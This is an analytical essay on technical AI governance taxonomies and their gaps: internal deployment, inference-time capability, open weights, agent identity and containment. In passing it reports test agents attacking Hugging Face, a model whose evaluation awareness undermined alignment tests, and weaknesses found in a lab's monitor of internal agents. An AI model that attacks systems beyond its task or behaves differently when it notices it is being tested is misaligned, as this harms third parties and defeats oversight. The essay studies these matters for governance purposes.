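Tractability differs from the readiness that Ansari rated. A mechanism can be fully ready and still be a poor use of research money, because little remains to be discovered. For example, physical inspection of data centres is ready now, so a government that wants more of it should probably hire inspectors rather than fund research.

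How a funder would spend $10 million depends on which classification they use. A funder persuaded by Barnett and Scher might spend it on ways to monitor chips, while one following the expert survey would pay for tests of dangerous abilities. Someone using the Singapore reports would first have to pick a policy area. Neither the Chinese team's three kinds of security nor Reuel and Bucknall's grid would determine how to spend the money.

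Reuel and Bucknall meant their catalogue to be neutral on which governance proposals are desirable, so people who disagree about the proposals can still use it. An official who wants to ban open-weight models and one who wants to protect them can both look up research on resistance to modification. Someone who rejects a ranking's premise, however, has to redo the ranking. In the expert survey, changing the budget could move an area 40 places. Barnett and Scher's agenda puts a halt first, and the reason for doing so could disappear if the reader feared a different catastrophe.

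An advantage of ranking research areas is that later events can show whether the ranking was right, and others can learn from the result. The expert survey ranked all six of its areas on interactions between agents in the top 18, including one on detecting collusion. Sixteen months after the survey closed, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The third-ranked area included tests of models' awareness of their situation. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo Research had found that Claude Opus 4.6's outputs so often stated that it was being tested that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence about its alignment. Two successes don't validate a ranking, especially as O'Brien and colleagues did not ask for predictions, but they give readers more evidence than an unordered list could.

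Several of these schemes also favor work on forecasting and testing what models can do. The experts put forecasting new abilities first, Barnett and Scher mark understanding and forecasting what models can do as relevant to all four scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues want harder tests of dangerous capabilities. A funder who can't decide between the schemes' premises could reasonably start with this work.

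That agreement depends on a shared concern with severe harm from the most capable models. If a biased hiring system wrongly rejected 200,000 applicants and each lost $5,000 in wages, the total loss would be $1 billion, a tenth of the expert survey's threshold for severe harm. No area from the survey's fairness or privacy categories reached the top 40, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that the many machine-learning academics among their respondents may have skewed the results away from both subjects.

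## What the 2024 survey left out

Unlike the expert survey, Reuel and Bucknall's catalogue doesn't score research areas, so its gaps have other causes. They excluded some subjects on purpose and chose not to compare the problems they listed. They also gave little space to several subjects that have grown a great deal since 2024.

### Subjects the authors excluded

The largest exclusion is work that directly makes AI systems safer, which Reuel and Bucknall leave out because it has a different aim. The survey also excludes organisational processes, international dynamics, effects on labour, governments' own use of AI, and the use of AI to defend against AI harms.

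Reuel and Bucknall's targets are data, compute, models and deployment. They leave out organisational processes, which they regard as mostly non-technical. This is a good reason to leave out the writing of company procedures, but a weaker one for leaving out checks on whether the procedures work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report what share of the changes to their training software a human expert reviews, and by what methods. Suppose one company reviews every change in a hurry and catches half of the harmful ones. Another carefully reviews 60% of changes and catches 90% of the harmful ones it sees, or 54% overall. The first company reports a higher share of changes reviewed but catches a smaller share of the harmful ones. To find that out, engineers would have to plant faulty changes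 and count how many the reviewers notice, which is technical work.

International dynamics also have a technical side. MIRI's *Summary* of its papers for the 2026 ICML conference describes an analysis of how states that distrust one another could verify limits on AI research. It covers more than 20 options, including international search warrants, ordinary intelligence gathering and automated reviews of training code that involve a human only when necessary. If a laboratory made 100,000 changes to its code, 10 of them forbidden, software that caught 90% of the forbidden changes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would send about 509 changes to human inspectors. The inspectors would never see the other 99.5%, so the laboratory would keep most of its secrets. But if the laboratory could run the software itself, it could rewrite a forbidden change until it passed. Preventing that is a problem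 in security and verification, so it would fit the survey's categories well. The exclusion makes sense for the question of whether the states sign such an agreement, which is a matter for diplomats.

For labour, the survey stops short of what happens to workers, which is mainly a question for economists.

The exclusion of governments' own use of AI is the hardest to defend. It probably keeps the subject manageable, since the survey mostly treats governments as the ones doing the governing. But the tools for examining a company's AI system also work on a ministry's, and Pozniak and Sania apply all six capacities to foreign policy. They argue that oversight is weakest here. The state has strategic reasons to conceal what it uses, its supplier has commercial and contractual reasons to say little, and a mistaken sanction or misread signal can harm people in other countries who can't vote out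 the officials responsible. A public body may also come to depend so heavily on one supplier's data systems that it can't easily switch.

The survey covers some uses of AI as a defence, such as models that red-team other models and classifiers that screen what users send. It leaves out AI that protects society without governing any AI system, such as software that finds and repairs flaws in a hospital's network. This omission is consistent with the definition of technical AI governance, but it makes the survey less useful to a funder who wants the kind of research that the 2026 Singapore Consensus groups under societal resilience.

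### Judgements the authors declined to make

Reuel and Bucknall don't rank their problems by importance, compare how feasible they are, suggest an order for solving them or estimate what solving them would cost. They left out the ranking to stay neutral. To say that locating chips matters more than detecting deepfakes, for example, they would have had to take a position on export controls and on how bad deepfakes are.

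Disagreement over policy is a weaker reason for leaving out feasibility and cost, since someone who opposes export controls can still agree with a supporter about how long a chip location check would take to build. Reuel and Bucknall sometimes comment on feasibility, for example when they call the AI Act's detection requirements unrealizable with the tools of the time, but they don't do it systematically. A better reason for the omission is that such estimates go out of date quickly, as the forecasts for chip location did within a year.

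The survey's grid doesn't show which tools depend on others, so a funder deciding what to support first would have to work that out alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, labels some controls "foundational". These include a log of everything each agent did and passed on, and a lasting identity for each agent to log those actions against. Investigators who have neither can't reconstruct a failure, however good their other software is.

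A catalogue of open problems also leaves out measures that already work. The MIRI analysis singles out legal protection for whistleblowers as easy to introduce and needing no technical research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that California's law gives certain employees this protection and New York's RAISE Act doesn't. Adding it might be more useful to a New York legislator than answering several of the survey's 101 questions.

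### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies use models themselves, often months before release, but none of the survey's 38 problem areas is devoted to this *internal deployment*. In April 2025, the month the survey appeared in a journal, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that there appeared to be no governance of internal deployment for the most advanced systems. It also found that "deploy" could, in most of the cases it examined, mean more than public or commercial release. The survey's deployment column could be read generously to include internal use, but several problems in it, such as obtaining records of customers' conversations, would make little sense inside a laboratory.

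Internal models differ from products in ways that matter for governance. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or launch a training run. Users, journalists and competitors may notice when a product misbehaves, but outsiders learn about an internal model only if the company chooses to tell them.

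They then examined how four sets of rules, in force or proposed in January 2026, treat internal use. A proposed federal law in the United States would be enforceable only once a company released a system. California and New York cover internal use but leave key terms, such as "extensively", undefined. The European rules appear to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those built solely for scientific research, but the provider decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. California and New York ask for a summary of internal use every quarter, so a company that updates its model weekly would go through about 13 versions between summaries. This analysis of legal texts identifies ways to escape oversight but doesn't show that any company has used them.

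Charnock and colleagues discuss what companies should disclose about internal deployment. Kwon and Casper define an internally deployed system as one that only its developer uses, but Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as generating training data or maintaining the training software, even if customers can buy the same model. Their definition fits the risk better, because a flaw that a model slips into the training software does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. It also gives regulators more to watch, since a company that uses all its products in its own research would have to report on all of them.

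Much of this work is AI research. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Claude Mythos Preview. Reuel and Bucknall ask how to predict AI progress, but none of their problem areas covers measuring how much of the research AI already does. Charnock and colleagues suggest measuring this by having developers report whether their models work for minutes, hours or days without human direction, and what share of the company's inference goes to internal models.

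These figures could reveal a company's research strategy, and news that a competitor had moved its chips to internal research might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted auditors. Some evidence suggests that such outsiders are useful. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

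In April 2026 they recommended reporting scores on SWE-Bench Pro and other benchmarks at least every 90 days, but three months later OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### Ability that comes after training

Reuel and Bucknall discuss how to distinguish inference from training, the emissions inference causes, and screening dangerous requests during inference. None of their problem areas concerns how models gain ability by making many attempts or reasoning for longer. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers this and gives two further reasons why ability increasingly depends on what happens after training. A modest model can become a powerful agent once a developer connects it to tools and a lasting memory, and developers can compress abilities that used to need a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

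In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model compensates with more inference. That would take the model from ten times the European threshold to a tenth of it. The net saving in compute depends on how many questions the model answers. Suppose the extra inference uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP per question. The developer has saved 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, so total compute stays lower until the model has answered about 500 million questions. A public service with 10 million questions a day would reach that number in 50 days. A company that put 10,000 hard research questions to the model would use only 2 × 10^21 FLOP on extra inference, about 0.002% of the training saving. Extra inference is therefore especially suited to internal use, which outsiders can't see.

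Oversight methods designed for training don't transfer easily to inference. It is feasible to check the identity of a customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks, but inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring one training run does.

Ansari's readiness ratings apply to commercial providers, not to models that people run on their own machines. Casper's list of 16 technical challenges for open-weight models goes further than the survey on these. Four of the survey's six security areas for models and deployment assume that somebody controls the weights: preventing theft, sharing control, detecting attacks and screening requests for dual-use abilities. Once a developer publishes the weights, only the other two, unlearning and resistance to modification, still help. Casper calls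 research on open-weight safety nascent and argues that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

### Telling agents apart

The survey mentions the difficulty of telling which agent in a group caused harm, but it has no problem area on the infrastructure that would make this easier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), published six months after the first version of the survey, proposes three parts. *Identity binding* links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as the company that runs it. *Certification* gives assurance about how the agent behaves, and an *agent ID* holds the certificates and other information about one running copy. If an agent makes a phone call, for example, the call could carry the identity of the person controlling the agent, which would help scam victims find someone to hold responsible.

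The ID has to identify the individual copy, not just the model. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of a model under one name, and its log shows 40 attempts to delete customers' files. If one copy made all 40, the cause may be the instructions someone gave it. If 40 copies made one attempt each, the cause is more likely the model, and the company should probably stop all 500.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether these systems would work at scale, given their cost and the possibility of tampering. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated task. An ID would therefore lead investigators to a company without settling the company's liability. One way around this is to assign responsibility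 to particular roles in advance, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The survey defines security as protecting the components of AI systems from outsiders, which leaves out protecting others from attacks by AI systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The attack technically fits the definition because Hugging Face stores such components, but only as a security problem for Hugging Face, and the survey's advice would have been the same if the intruders had been human. If the agents had broken into a hospital's payroll instead, the definition would not have covered the attack at all.

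Other parts of the survey cover pieces of the case:

| Problem area | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of agents (assessment) | Tests that might reveal a tendency to attack systems outside the task | Treats testing as a way to find danger, when here the test was the danger |
| Detection of attacks (security) | Software that could also flag suspicious actions by an agent | Looks for people attacking or misusing a model |
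| Clarifying risks, including incident databases (ecosystem monitoring) | Lessons for other developers | Comes after the harm, and depends on someone reporting it |
| Deployment corrections (operationalization) | Removing the agents' tools or shutting them down | Three of the five corrections restrict users, and these agents had none |

The later work on internal deployment also leaves out models under test. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, in which a system isn't yet in operation, so such a model is still in development. Charnock and colleagues count models that carry out evaluations as internally deployed, but not the models being evaluated. However, Kwon and Casper find that the duty to report serious incidents under the European rules applies throughout a model's life.

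Agent IDs would have helped only partly. A website can refuse visitors without an ID, but an agent that is breaking in has no reason to present one. The developer's own logs would be more useful to investigators if they recorded each copy's actions separately and the agents couldn't alter them.

Containment is the ability to keep an AI system within the limits its operator has set and to stop it if it exceeds them. The survey's six capacities already cover much of what a regulator would need for this. Testing whether an isolated environment holds is assessment, checking a developer's claim that it holds is verification, and deciding how strong it must be is operationalization. Building the environment fits none of these three, but it could go under security, where the survey already puts the design of tamper-resistant chips. Widening security to cover protection from AI systems as well as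 protection of them, and widening the deployment target to include models that a company is testing or using internally, seems simpler than adding containment as a seventh capacity.

This would move the field closer to AI safety, where researchers study the same problem under the name "control". The overlap would be manageable if security included only restraints that work from outside the model, such as isolation, monitoring and off-switches. Training an agent not to try to break out would remain safety research.

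Reuel and Bucknall's general defence is that no single taxonomy is correct. This is a fair answer to someone who would rather file unlearning under data, because a reader can find it in either place. It is less help to an official who wants to know how to keep agents away from other people's computers during testing and finds no entry under any heading. Reuel and Bucknall could add an entry to the survey's online repository without changing the grid.
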